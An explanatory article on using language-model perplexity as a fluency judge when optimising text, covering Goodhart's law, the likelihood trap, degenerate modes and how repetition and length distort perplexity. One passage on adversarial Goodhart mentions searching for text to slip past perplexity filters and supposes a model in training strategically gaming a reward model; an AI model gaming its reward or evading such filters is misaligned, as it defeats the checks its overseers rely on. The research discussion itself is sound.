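# Optimising text against a language model that scores fluency

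## Fluency judges, the text they score, and Goodhart's law

A fluency judge is a model whose score is used as a proxy for how natural a text is, meaning how far a competent reader would accept it as something a person might write in that setting. Researchers add a judge to programs that search automatically for text with some other effect, because without one these programs tend to return strings that nobody would write. Most judges measure something narrower than naturalness, which is how predictable the text is to a language model. Predictability and naturalness correlate fairly well in ordinary writing, but less well in text that a program has selected for its score.

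### Why programs search for text

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Researchers can learn what part of a model does by searching for input that activates it. They have long done this with image-recognition networks by adjusting an image until a chosen neuron (one of the network's internal units) responds as strongly as possible, then looking at the image. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) applied the method to text in *Fluent dreaming for language models*. For one neuron in the language model Pythia-12B, their search found "for example", "i.e.", combinations of the two, and the misspelling "exmaple", which a researcher could otherwise have found only by scanning a large dataset.

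In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) instead audited a model by searching for prompts that lead it to outputs its makers would want to know about before release. They found French words that the model continued in English, and found that it continued "Florida governor" with "Rick Scott", who no longer held the office. Other researchers tune prompts by having a program reword an instruction until a model does its task better.

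The number of possible strings makes all of this hard. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) count 884,647 words of running text in Shakespeare, of which 29,066 are distinct. Those distinct words allow about 7 × 10¹⁷ four-word sequences, and Shakespeare's works contain fewer than 900,000 of them. Some of the unused sequences would be good English, but the great majority would not. A search that ranks strings only by their effect on a neuron does not favour the readable ones. Jones and colleagues describe the prompts from their first experiments as "often unnatural or gibberish", and one of their French prompts reads "faire affluent lieu versdu".

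Gibberish can also activate a neuron, so the preference for fluent text needs justification. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), a set of test tasks for this kind of search, gives four reasons: fluent inputs are more likely to occur when people actually use the model, harder to detect, more revealing of the mechanism inside, and more representative of other inputs with the same effect. The paper presents these as assumptions and does not test them individually, though the first is hard to dispute.

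In *R&R*, Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2021) wanted to alter sentences in ways that people would still find fluent. Ideally a person would check every candidate, but a search may go through many thousands of them, and they call human evaluation intractable at that scale. They used a language model's perplexity instead during the search and left the final check to people.

### Perplexity

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to each candidate for the next one. The product of these probabilities along a text is the probability of the whole text:

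$$P(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

The product shrinks with every token, so a long text looks improbable beside a short one whatever its quality. Programs therefore take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum (the text's log-probability), and divide by the number of tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of that average with its sign reversed:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)=P(w_1,\dots,w_N)^{-1/N}$$

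If a model assigns the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to the four tokens of a text, their product is 1/256. The perplexity is the fourth root of the inverse, 256, which is 4. Jurafsky and Martin interpret perplexity as a weighted count of the options at each step, so the model's average uncertainty here was the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens. A perfectly predictable text has a perplexity of 1, and there is no upper limit.

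The logarithm of perplexity is the average cross-entropy per token, and papers report either one. Thompson and colleagues give a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 for twelve-token extracts from the Pile, a large text collection, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 40. An extract one standard deviation above that mean has a perplexity of about 121.

The probability a language model gives a text is a rough guide to its fluency. A model gives "all of a sudden I notice three guys standing on the sidewalk" a far higher probability than the same words in scrambled order. But the score depends on the model as well as the text. Jurafsky and Martin show this with a toy language of three colour words and the text "red red red red blue". The text has a perplexity of 3 under a model that gives each colour a probability of 1/3, but 1.89 under a model that gives red 0.8 and the other two colours 0.1 each.

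Perplexity is normally used to compare language models. Researchers test the models on the same human-written text, which none of the models has seen, and the one with the lowest perplexity is the best predictor. On 1.5 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, a model that ignored context scored 962, and one that used the two preceding words scored 109. A fluency judge instead uses a single fixed model to compare texts. Perplexity then has to measure how natural each text is, which was not in doubt for the *Wall Street Journal*.

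### The penalised objective and its four roles

Most methods in this field combine the wanted effect and the judge's score in one formula. Write *t* for a candidate text, *f*(*t*) for the strength of the effect, and *J* for the judge:

$$L_\lambda(t)=f(t)-\lambda\,\log \mathrm{PPL}_J(t)$$

The program looks for the text with the highest *L*. The weight λ, which is zero or more, sets how much of the effect the search will give up for a lower perplexity; at zero the judge drops out and the gibberish returns. Thompson and colleagues write the penalty as an average cross-entropy that they subtract. Jones and colleagues add an average log-probability, which comes to the same thing. (The formula that Graham and colleagues print has a sign the wrong way round, though their description of it is correct.)

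In one example of this trade-off, Thompson and colleagues searched for twelve-token prompts that would make Pythia-12B continue with "dog", without using the word itself in the prompt. They measured the effect as a difference in logits, the model's raw scores for possible next tokens. A positive difference means that "dog" is the most likely continuation.

| Perplexity | Logit difference for "dog" | Prompt |
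|---|---|---|
| 72 | −1.58 | animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a |
| 91 | 0.97 | animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your |
| 208 | 3.24 | canine not running is shown by 1. >The |
| 18,840 | 4.62 | begins "canine reading Bh triv" and ends in stray punctuation |

Perplexity rises about ninetyfold between the last two rows, while the effect increases by 1.38. In the upper rows, a prompt with a perplexity of 91 is within one standard deviation of the average for real text, even though it opens an English clause with the French word for animals. Extracts from the Pile also start in mid-sentence and can look odd out of context, so the comparison makes the prompt seem more natural than a reader would find it.

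A search like this involves four roles. The optimiser is whatever selects text by score. It may be a program that swaps tokens, a model in reinforcement learning (training by reward), or a group of researchers who choose between methods by their published figures. The target model is the model whose behaviour or internal activity the text should influence. The fluency judge computes the text's perplexity. The reader is the person or model that finally receives the text and for whom it should be natural.

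One model can fill two of these roles. In the "dog" search, Thompson and colleagues used Pythia-12B as both the target model and the judge, for simplicity. The perplexity in the table is therefore self-perplexity, which the target model computes on the prompt it receives. A separate judge would also have worked if both models divided text into the same tokens, and they report that larger judges produced prompts that were easier for people to understand. The optimiser maximises a formula with terms for the target model and the judge, but none for the reader, who in their case was a researcher trying to make sense of a neuron.

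Judges come in several kinds:

- An n-gram model estimates the probability of a word from counts of how often it followed the previous one, two or three words in some collection of text.
- A neural language model computes the same kind of probability with a trained network that takes in much more of the preceding text, and it is the usual source of perplexity scores today.
- A prompted judge is a language model that researchers ask in words whether a text is fluent, as *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) did with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite.
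- Human judges come closest to what naturalness means, but they are too slow to score every candidate and mostly serve to check one of the other kinds.

Graham and colleagues made such a check on a subset of their examples and found a correlation of 0.94 between human ratings of fluency and the judge's score. They also cite earlier work in which most automatic measures of fluency agreed poorly with human judgments when no reference text was available.

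### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) starts from the popular version, that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target. Low perplexity and naturalness go together in text that people wrote for their own purposes, and the penalised objective puts pressure on that regularity.

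Optimisation can exploit the effect term too. One task in *ContextBench* is to rewrite a sentence in a story about a politician's healthcare plan so that a model expects experts to call the plan "rash". Graham and colleagues' search returned "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache", which makes "rash" more likely, but in the sense of a skin complaint. When they inspected 20 stories by hand, they found that the same method had inserted the target word in 8 of them. An optimiser can therefore satisfy either term of the formula without doing what its author wanted, though cheating on the effect term is usually easy to spot.

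*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can occur with fluency judges, often together, but they need different remedies.

Regressional Goodhart arises from selecting on any imperfect measure. Let the measure *M* be the goal *G* plus random error. Selecting for a high *M* then selects partly for *G* and partly for error that raises *M*. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. An example for fluency is a program that samples a thousand sentences and keeps the one with the lowest perplexity. That sentence is probably more natural than the average candidate, but its score is probably also partly due to luck, such as a topic that was common in the judge's training data, so it will be less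 natural than its score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable because every inexact measure has it.

The harm from optimising an imperfect measure depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* analyses the same simple model and finds only a weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution. If very large errors are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's own distribution), the effect is strong, and among the top values of the measure, a higher score goes with a *worse* result on the goal. This is a mathematical result about a simple model, and it doesn't establish which kind of error a fluency judge makes. Still, it means that a high average correlation, even one of 0.94, gives little reassurance. A search returns the texts with the most extreme scores, and an average over all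 the examples may hide how the judge performs on those texts.

In causal Goodhart, someone changes the measure without getting closer to the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of learned judges that score a model's answers, illustrates this with answer length. If long answers are often good because they contain more information, a judge may reward length, and an optimiser will then produce longer answers that are no better. Similarly, if careful writers use stock connecting phrases, those phrases will be associated with readable text. A fluency judge may then reward them, and an optimiser can add "on the other hand" to a string of nonsense without making it more readable.

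Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. A token search has no aims, so the term does not fit the neuron experiments. It does fit a person who runs a search to get text past somebody else's perplexity filter, which rejects text whose perplexity is too high. Thompson and colleagues mention this as a possible use of their method in testing a model's defences. A model in training could in principle also be the second party. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, published in 2022, leaves that case out because it considers the models in its experiments incapable of such strategies, and it warns that its results may not hold for models that are capable of them.

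Extremal Goodhart is probably the variant that matters most for fluency judges. It occurs when a measure tracks the goal well over the range where somebody checked it, but the optimiser moves outside that range. Graham and colleagues found that lower cross-entropy meant more fluent text over most of the scale, but that very low values often came from repeating the same word. They therefore counted only outputs with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, a range they matched to human writing. Discounting high fluency scores somewhat, which is the remedy for regressional Goodhart, would not have helped, because at that end of the scale a better score meant less fluent text.

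Jones and colleagues had a similar problem with a neural toxicity classifier, which they first used to search for harmless prompts with toxic continuations. Their optimiser found text that fooled the classifier but wasn't toxic. The classifier had presumably learned from comments that people wrote, while the search produced strings that people don't write. They stopped using it to score whole texts and switched to a cruder measure, which adds up a separate toxicity score for each token.

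## Why the most probable text is not the most natural

Graham and colleagues had to set a lower limit on cross-entropy because their most predictable outputs often repeated a single word. Researchers had run into the same problem years earlier when they tried to make language models write well by picking the most probable text, so it may not be just a quirk of Graham and colleagues' search or judge. Linguists have also argued since the 1950s about how much a sentence's probability reveals about its grammar. Both lines of work suggest that a search can make a text much more probable without making it more natural.

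### Four properties in one score

A fluency score conflates four properties of a text. Probability is a number that a particular model assigns to the text. Acceptability is how well-formed the text seems to speakers of the language. Linguists use speakers' judgments as evidence of grammaticality, which is whether the text follows the rules of the language. Naturalness is whether a person might have written it. Quality is how well it serves its purpose, such as telling a story or answering a question.

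Text can be probable, grammatical or natural without being all three. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, report that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge". The linguist Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, but hardly anybody would write it except as an example. *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (2018) uses it to distinguish grammaticality from acceptability, and adds that people also accept ungrammatical sentences in poems and informal settings. "Long time no see" breaks the usual rules of English but sounds natural.

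Natural text can also be bad. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) point out in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* that people say "I don't know" quite often, but a chatbot that gave this reply every time would be a poor conversationalist. Each reply would still be probable, grammatical and natural.

### What probability reveals about grammar

Chomsky used his sentence in 1957 to argue that probability and grammaticality are separate. He wrote that ranking word sequences by how closely they approximate English statistically would scatter grammatical and ungrammatical ones throughout the list. Fernando Pereira answered in 2000 with an experiment that *Construct a Sentence with Multiple Specified Words* (2022) recounts. He trained a simple statistical model on newspaper text, and it gave Chomsky's sentence a much higher probability than ungrammatical sequences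 of the same five words. So probability does reflect grammar, at least when the words stay the same.

Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, compared model probabilities with human judgments on a larger scale. They used sentences that they had translated into another language and back, which leaves errors of varying severity. Raw probability suits this comparison badly, since long sentences and rare words both lower it. The most successful of their corrected scores was the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR:

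$$\mathrm{SLOR}(S)=\frac{\log P_m(S)-\log P_u(S)}{|S|}$$

Here *P*ₘ is the probability of the sentence *S* under the model, and |*S*| is its length. *P*ᵤ is the probability *S* would have if each word's probability depended only on how common the word is, so subtracting it removes the penalty for rare words. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports a best correlation of 0.53 with human ratings, which accounts for a little over a quarter of the variation. The abstract of *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability* warns against simply reducing acceptability to probability. Perplexity corrects for length but not for rare words, so a fluency judge that uses it will give a lower score to a well-formed sentence about an unusual subject.

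Hu and colleagues explain why no correction of this kind works very well. In their account, a writer first has a message *m* and then puts it into words, either correctly (*g* = 1) or with an error (*g* = 0). The probability of a string *s* adds up all the ways in which it could have come about:

$$P(s)=\sum_{m}\sum_{g\in\{0,1\}}P(s\mid m,g)\,P(g\mid m)\,P(m)$$

A string can be probable because it is correct or because its message is common. Suppose people write about one moon a thousand times as often as about several, and one writer in 500 drops the final "s" of the verb. "The moon emerge" will then appear twice as often as "The moons emerge", and a model that has learned these frequencies exactly should rank the ungrammatical one higher.

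Probability is informative about grammar when the message stays the same. Hu and colleagues tested models on pairs of sentences that differed in one error, and the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. They then pooled the sentences and tried five scores for separating the grammatical from the ungrammatical ones. The best were SLOR and the average log-probability per token, which ranks texts exactly as perplexity does. Even with these scores, a random grammatical sentence from the pool scores better than a random ungrammatical one at most three times in four.

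A program that searches for fluent text compares candidates that say different things, or nothing. It can lower their perplexity by switching to a more common message as well as by fixing their grammar. A model like GPT-2 assigns a lower perplexity to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge".

### The likelihood trap

One obvious way to generate text with a language model is to look for the most probable text according to the model. Beam search does this approximately by extending several partial texts at once and keeping the most probable ones. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) used beam search to have a large version of GPT-2 continue the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The continuation cites a study and then repeats the name of a Mexican university until it breaks off.

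Holtzman and colleagues also tried the simple method of drawing each token at random according to its probability, which produced incoherent text about "Bolivian Cavalleros". Across 5,000 generated passages, beam search text was more probable than human writing, and randomly drawn text was less probable. They concluded that good generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human text, and that a lower perplexity is not an improvement.

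Zhang and colleagues collected continuations with a wide range of log-probabilities under the model, and 146 crowdworkers rated the quality of 100 of them on a five-point scale. Ratings rose with log-probability up to −58.09 and then fell, a pattern Zhang and colleagues call the likelihood trap. One of their prompts was a complaint about a company's phone menu. At a log-probability of −229, the continuation was a jumble of broken names; at −86, it was a reasonable sentence about the company's excuses; and at −23, it copied the prompt.

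With 100 sentences, the exact turning point is uncertain, and it depends on the model and text length. For a text of 30 tokens, the length Zhang and colleagues used when comparing generation methods, −58.09 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7. Other researchers have since reproduced the general shape, so it is better established than the number.

Fewer than 0.5% of the texts that Zhang and colleagues drew from the model for one prompt were beyond the turning point. Someone who checked a judge against ordinary samples would rarely see the region where it fails, and would report a healthy positive correlation. But an optimiser that minimises perplexity moves towards that region. Zhang and colleagues also built a generation method that favoured probable sentences but discarded any beyond the turning point, and it still performed poorly compared with methods that choose one token at a time.

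### How much information people expect

Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the most probable text is unnatural because writers try to avoid stating the obvious. If a reader could have guessed every word, there was little reason to write the text. Choosing the most predictable continuation at every step therefore works against this aim.

This is a conjecture about writers' purposes, but the statistics of human text are consistent with it. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) used five language models to find the probability rank of each token in fiction, encyclopedia articles and news reports. The median token ranked first or second, but the average rank was between 50 and 155, depending on the kind of text. About 18% of tokens were outside the model's ten most probable. In a separate analysis with GPT-2 models, 42% of the tokens in content words (such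 as nouns and verbs) were outside the top ten, compared with 12% of those in function words such as "the" and "of". People mostly write words that a model ranks as probable and occasionally use an improbable one, usually one that carries meaning.

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, turned this idea into a testable claim. Information theory defines the information in a text *y* as its negative log-probability, so a surprising text carries more of it. The average over everything a model *q* might produce is the model's entropy:

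$$I(y)=-\log q(y),\qquad H(q)=-\sum_{y}q(y)\log q(y)$$

The expected information hypothesis holds that text which people perceive as human-like usually carries an amount of information close to the entropy of natural language:

$$H(p)-\varepsilon\;\le\; I(y)\;\le\; H(p)+\varepsilon$$

Here *p* is the true distribution of natural text, which a good model *q* approximates, and ε is a margin. Text above the interval is hard to process, and text below it is dull.

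In Jurafsky and Martin's toy language, the most probable text carries much less information than the average text. Their second model gives the word "red" a probability of 0.8 and the two other colours 0.1 each. In natural logarithms, "red" carries 0.22 units of information and each of the others 2.30. The average weighted by probability, which is the entropy, is 0.64 per word, or 12.8 for a text of twenty words. The most probable text of that length is "red" twenty times, which carries only 4.5 units. Its perplexity is 1.25, whereas the entropy corresponds to a perplexity of 1.89.

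Suppose every text in a language has twenty words, each of which is independently "red" with probability 0.8 or one of two other colours with probability 0.1 each, and a model matches these probabilities exactly. The most probable text is twenty reds, but the model would produce it only about once in 87 attempts. A particular text with sixteen reds and four other words is 4,096 times less probable, but there are 77,520 such texts, so together they turn up far more often. About 60% of the texts the model produces have three, four or five words in other colours, which puts their log-probability within one standard deviation of the mean. A search for the text with the lowest perplexity would still return twenty reds, even though the model describes the language perfectly.

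Meister and colleagues tested the hypothesis with a version of GPT-2 that they had trained to write stories and a second model that summarised news. For each prompt, they estimated the entropy from 100 samples. Annotators rated human texts and the output of several generation methods, judging the stories on fluency and naturalness. The information content of the human texts and the best-rated generated texts clustered around the entropy, while the worst-rated ones carried much less information. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy had a significantly higher average rating than the others.

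The worst texts may have been too predictable partly because several of the generation methods, including beam search, favour probable text. A token search that starts from gibberish begins with text that is too unpredictable, so lower perplexity probably does mean better text until it reaches the perplexity of human writing.

Even a text with the right amount of information can be bad. Garcés Arias and colleagues trained classifiers to tell human from machine text using only two features, the average log-probability under a reference model and the variety of word sequences. The classifiers were very accurate. But the correlation between their estimates that a machine had written a text and 300 human ratings of quality was 0.097, too small to distinguish from zero. This is not a direct test of perplexity, because those estimates differ from the text's probability under a language model. It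 does show that such statistics can separate human from machine text very well and still carry almost no information about which texts people find good.

### Degenerate modes

A model's mode is its single most probable output, which beam search only approximates. In 2019 Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne used an exact search to show that this approximation did not explain a translation model's bad results. For 51.8% of the English sentences they tested, the model's most probable German translation was the empty string.

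Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, extended the exact search to larger models and other tasks. The most probable output was empty for 57.7% of sentences in a Chinese–English translation model, for 28.7% of inputs to a story-writing model, and for 70.7% of instructions given to LLaMA, a general-purpose language model with seven billion parameters. When LLaMA's most probable output was not empty, it often repeated the prompt. For Guanaco, a version of LLaMA trained further for conversation, the most probable output was empty for only 7.7% of prompts, but it was often copied from part of the prompt.

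Yoshida and colleagues trace this to a small amount of contamination in the training data. Suppose that a task has *N* equally good outputs, and that a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of *B* bad outputs instead. A perfectly trained model gives each good output the probability (1 − ε)/*N* and each bad one ε/*B*. A bad output is then the mode whenever

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{B}>\frac{1-\varepsilon}{N}$$

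If there are ten possible bad outputs and 20 correct translations of a short sentence, more than a third of the training examples would have to be bad before a bad output became the most probable one. For a scientific abstract, Yoshida and colleagues suppose that there are 2¹⁰⁰ good versions. With the same ten bad outputs, one bad example in a trillion would be more than enough. Sampling from the model would then produce a bad output once in a trillion attempts, yet each bad output would be more probable than any individual good one.

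The problem is worse in open-ended tasks because the probability of good outputs is spread over more texts, while the empty string remains a single text. In the translation model, the probability of an empty output fell as the source sentences got longer, but the most probable output (the mode) was empty more often, because the probability of any one good translation fell faster. LLaMA's non-empty modes were mostly responses to factual questions with one correct answer.

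Yoshida and colleagues also describe a case in which the most probable text is better than a typical one. If a model generates 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of a spelling error, a sampled story will contain about ten errors. The most probable story contains none, because the correct spelling is more likely than the mistake at every position. Gibberish from a token search resembles these errors, since there are countless varieties and each is improbable. Adding a fluency judge therefore helps at first, because it removes the kinds of bad text that come in many versions, but it is much less reliable against those that come in only a few.

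Yoshida and colleagues dispute the view that high probability and high quality are at odds. They searched for the most probable output of a given length, up to 12 tokens, and found that it was almost always good once the length allowed a full sentence. For one Chinese headline, the translation model's most probable output overall was an empty string, which was about five times as probable as its most probable 12-token output, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people". For LLaMA, they guided beam search with a classifier that recognised bad outputs. People preferred the results in 55% of comparisons with ordinary beam search, and preferred ordinary beam search in 30.5%.

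These results show that when the most probable text is bad, there is often good text of nearly the same probability. Perplexity is still not a good objective, because someone must first identify the type of bad output and exclude it. Fixing the length, as many token searches do, excludes the empty string. Dividing by length, as perplexity does, does not exclude copying, because copied text has a normal length. In a search for fluent text, the equivalent of a copied prompt is probably a stock phrase or a passage that the judge saw many times in training. Repetition, the most common route to low perplexity, has a separate mechanism. Twelve tokens is also too short for a text to become dull, so contaminated data and the reluctance to state the obvious may both contribute, in different kinds of output.

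### Aligned models

Most people now meet language models after alignment, in which developers train a model further on human preferences, often with a reward model that predicts how people would rate a text. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, asked what happens when the model from before alignment scores the text that the aligned model writes. An ideally aligned model *q*₊ reweights the original model *p* by the reward *r*, with a constant β that sets how strongly the reward counts:

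$$q_+(y)\propto p(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Taking logarithms gives log *q*₊(*y*) = log *p*(*y*) + *r*(*y*)/β + a constant. In a large collection of texts from the aligned model, the average of log *q*₊(*y*) is close to a fixed value, the model's negative entropy, so the averages of log *p*(*y*) and *r*(*y*)/β must add up to roughly a constant. If the average log-probability under the original model is 10 lower in one such collection than in another, the average reward is about 10β higher. Tan and colleagues also found this trade-off in publicly available aligned models, and they could change the balance between log-probability and reward by changing the sampling method.

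The result concerns averages over collections of texts and uses a reward model in place of human readers. Individual texts within one collection can show the opposite relation, a reversal called Simpson's paradox, which Tan and colleagues also observed. Still, researchers who compare ways of sampling from a chat model by scoring the output with the unaligned version may find that the method with the better perplexity gives people less of what they asked for.

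### Whether better models would close the gap

Much of this evidence comes from GPT-2 and other older models, and better training does remove some failures, as the drop in empty modes from LLaMA to Guanaco shows. But several of the arguments above apply even to a perfect model. The colour model describes its language exactly, and a perfectly trained model still has a degenerate mode if its data contain a little of the wrong kind of noise. Even if a model estimated perfectly how often people mention one moon or several, it should still give "The moon emerge" the higher probability if people make that slip often enough.

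Existing measurements agree with this. Hu and colleagues tested a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and a Llama 3 with 70 billion, and neither separated pooled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences with more than the three-in-four success described above. Llama 3 dates from 2024, and the strongest models of 2026 might do somewhat better. But to close the gap completely, a model would have to stop giving common messages a higher probability than rare ones, which would make it a worse model of what people write.

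Better models may also help because their internal states contain information that the probability obscures. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) averaged the internal states of each of 25 models over grammatical sentences and over ungrammatical ones, then used the difference between the averages to classify new sentences. Trained on example sentences from the linguistics literature, the method worked on 13% of 67 grammatical test sets for the smallest model and on 94% for one with 14 billion parameters.

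Li and Kim then deliberately made probability misleading by building the classifier from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Its accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model, so it was evidently not relying on probability. Scoring fluency with such a classifier would measure grammar more directly than perplexity does. However, the classifier would presumably also accept grammatical nonsense such as "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously". Li and Kim also tested it on benchmark sentences, not on text that a search had selected to score well on it.

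## How repetition, length and averaging lower perplexity

A model with accurate probabilities can still score fluency poorly because of how perplexity combines them. A token's surprisal is its negative log-probability, so a token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats (using the natural logarithm). Perplexity depends only on the average surprisal. Predictable tokens therefore lower perplexity even if they add nothing to the text, and the more of them there are, the less each improbable token raises it.

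### Repetition

Some repetition is natural in ordinary text. An article that has mentioned Michael Jordan will probably mention him again, so a good model should give "Jordan" a high probability after the next "Michael". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a circuit called an induction head that makes this kind of prediction by finding the earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieving the token that followed it.

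The same tendency gives pointless repetition a low perplexity. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, repeated sentences up to 100 times and measured the probability of each token in every copy. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens, and further copies raised it again until it levelled off. This happened with sentences from books and Wikipedia and, more weakly, with strings of random tokens. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" increased the probability of the final "A" from 0.03 to almost 1, which lowers its negative log-probability from 3.5 nats to nearly zero. Repetition also raised sentence probabilities in every model that paper tested, including some with 30 billion parameters.

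Models that generate speech behave similarly. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment that inserted the word "purple" into conversations where it had not come up. The more often it was inserted, the more often the two models generated it over the next 20 seconds.

According to *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026), some researchers blame repetition in the training text and others blame copying circuits in the trained network, though the two may be connected because repeated training data affects how those circuits form. Cleaner data might produce a better scoring model if the training text is mainly responsible. But if the fault lies mainly in the circuits, removing it could also remove the model's ability to predict "Jordan".

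The effect on perplexity is easy to calculate. If the tokens of a text cost *h* nats on average the first time and *c* nats in each of *k* further copies, the average over the whole is

$$\frac{h+kc}{k+1}$$

Suppose *h* is 4 and *c* is 0.5. The original text has a perplexity of 55. One extra copy reduces it to 9.5, and four extra copies reduce it to 3.3. With more copies, the average approaches *c*, so *h* hardly affects the perplexity.

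Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, measured how repetition affects perplexity, using 2,786 passages from Wikipedia articles that the site's editors had rated as good. They repeated the end of each passage and scored the result with GPT-2 Large.

| Repeated part | Mean perplexity | Passages whose perplexity rose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 412 | – |
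| Last token, once | 235 | 70% |
| Last token, 12 times | 35 | 0.4% |
| Last 10 tokens, once | 36 | 2.4% |
| Last 10 tokens, 12 times | 4.8 | 0% |

The second row is misleading because the mean perplexity fell even though perplexity rose for 70% of the passages, as it should have. The mean fell because a few passages started with enormous perplexities (the standard deviation was 3,546), which then dropped. Wang and colleagues count this row as evidence that even one repeated token lowers perplexity. The evidence is much stronger for longer or more frequent repeats, since nearly every passage had a lower perplexity after its last ten tokens were repeated once.

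Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*. They altered the internal activity of language models to make them write about a topic such as yoga, and wanted to know how much this damaged the text. When the alterations were too strong, the models repeated themselves. One continuation began normally and then repeated "initially" until it stopped, while another consisted mostly of the word "Yoga".

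Bhalla and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B both to compute the text's perplexity and to rate its coherence. The two results did not agree, and the researchers decided that the perplexities were not meaningful. They suggest that the highly repetitive outputs were to blame, since a model that has seen a token 20 times will predict it again. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the experiments on repeated sentences.

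Because one model produced both scores, the disagreement probably reflects how the model was used more than what it had learned about English. The coherence ratings were closer to human opinion, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.94 depending on which model had written the text. They were still imperfect, since the "initially" text got a 5 for coherence, the same as a readable passage about practising yoga.

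### Penalties for repetition

The usual remedy makes the model that writes the text less likely to choose tokens it has already used. A search program could subtract a similar penalty from each candidate's score. In *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) compare two common versions. One, which they call the repetition penalty, deducts a fixed amount from the raw score of any token that has already occurred, however often it has occurred. A large deduction prevents the model from using spaces and full stops properly, while a small one leaves some loops in place. In tests on science and mathematics questions, up to about 4% of outputs still degenerated when the models chose their tokens with little randomness.

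The frequency penalty grows each time a token occurs, regardless of the text's length, so in a long text it eventually suppresses common words that any writer would need. It can also replace one loop with a series of them. Ginart and colleagues show a model repeating a token until the penalty is too high, then choosing another token and repeating that.

Their own penalty is based on file compression, which saves space by replacing a repeated passage with a reference to its earlier occurrence. The penalty on a token depends on the length of the repeated passage it would extend and how far back the earlier occurrence is, up to 512 tokens. A common word in a new context therefore gets a much smaller penalty than the next word of a copied sentence. The penalty almost eliminated loops in the two models they tested, without lowering benchmark scores.

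However, their automatic search for loops only counted strings that occurred at least 20 times, so the result is weak evidence about a phrase that occurs three or four times. Ginart and colleagues expect the penalty to do worse when repetition is intended, as when a user asks for the letter "a" 100 times. It would presumably also do worse on the chorus of a song. Beyond 512 tokens, copying incurs no extra penalty. None of these penalties would detect a text that keeps making the same point in new words, or a model that writes the same text every time.

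Another option is to train the model to give repetition a lower probability. Xu and colleagues trained a model on artificially repeated sentences, aiming to make each token's probability shrink by a fixed factor from one copy to the next. They mixed in ordinary text to avoid penalising all repetition, since names, set phrases and proverbs have to recur. The training did not worsen the model's perplexity on normal text. In principle, a judge trained this way would give loops a high perplexity, but Xu and colleagues designed the method for generating text and trained only against repeated sentences, so it might not help with a single repeated word.

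### Length and punctuation

Longer texts tend to have lower perplexity, even though perplexity is normalised by the number of tokens. The model assigns low probability to the first tokens of a text because it has little or nothing to predict them from, and in a short text these tokens make up much of the average.

Most of the passages under 25 tokens in Wang and colleagues' collection had a perplexity between 100 and 1,000. Perplexity fell as passages got longer and was fairly stable above 100 tokens. In one example, the researchers split a passage about the emperor Nero into its two sentences. The first, with 17 tokens, had a perplexity of 77.3, and the second, with 10, had 187.9. The whole passage had a perplexity of 60.6, lower than either sentence alone.

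If the second sentence had been as hard to predict in context as it was by itself, the combined perplexity would have been about 107. For the combined perplexity to be 60.6, the second sentence must have had a perplexity of only about 40 when it followed the first. This is reasonable, since a sentence about Nero is easier to predict after another one about him. But the difference between 60.6 and 187.9 does not show that the longer text is better written.

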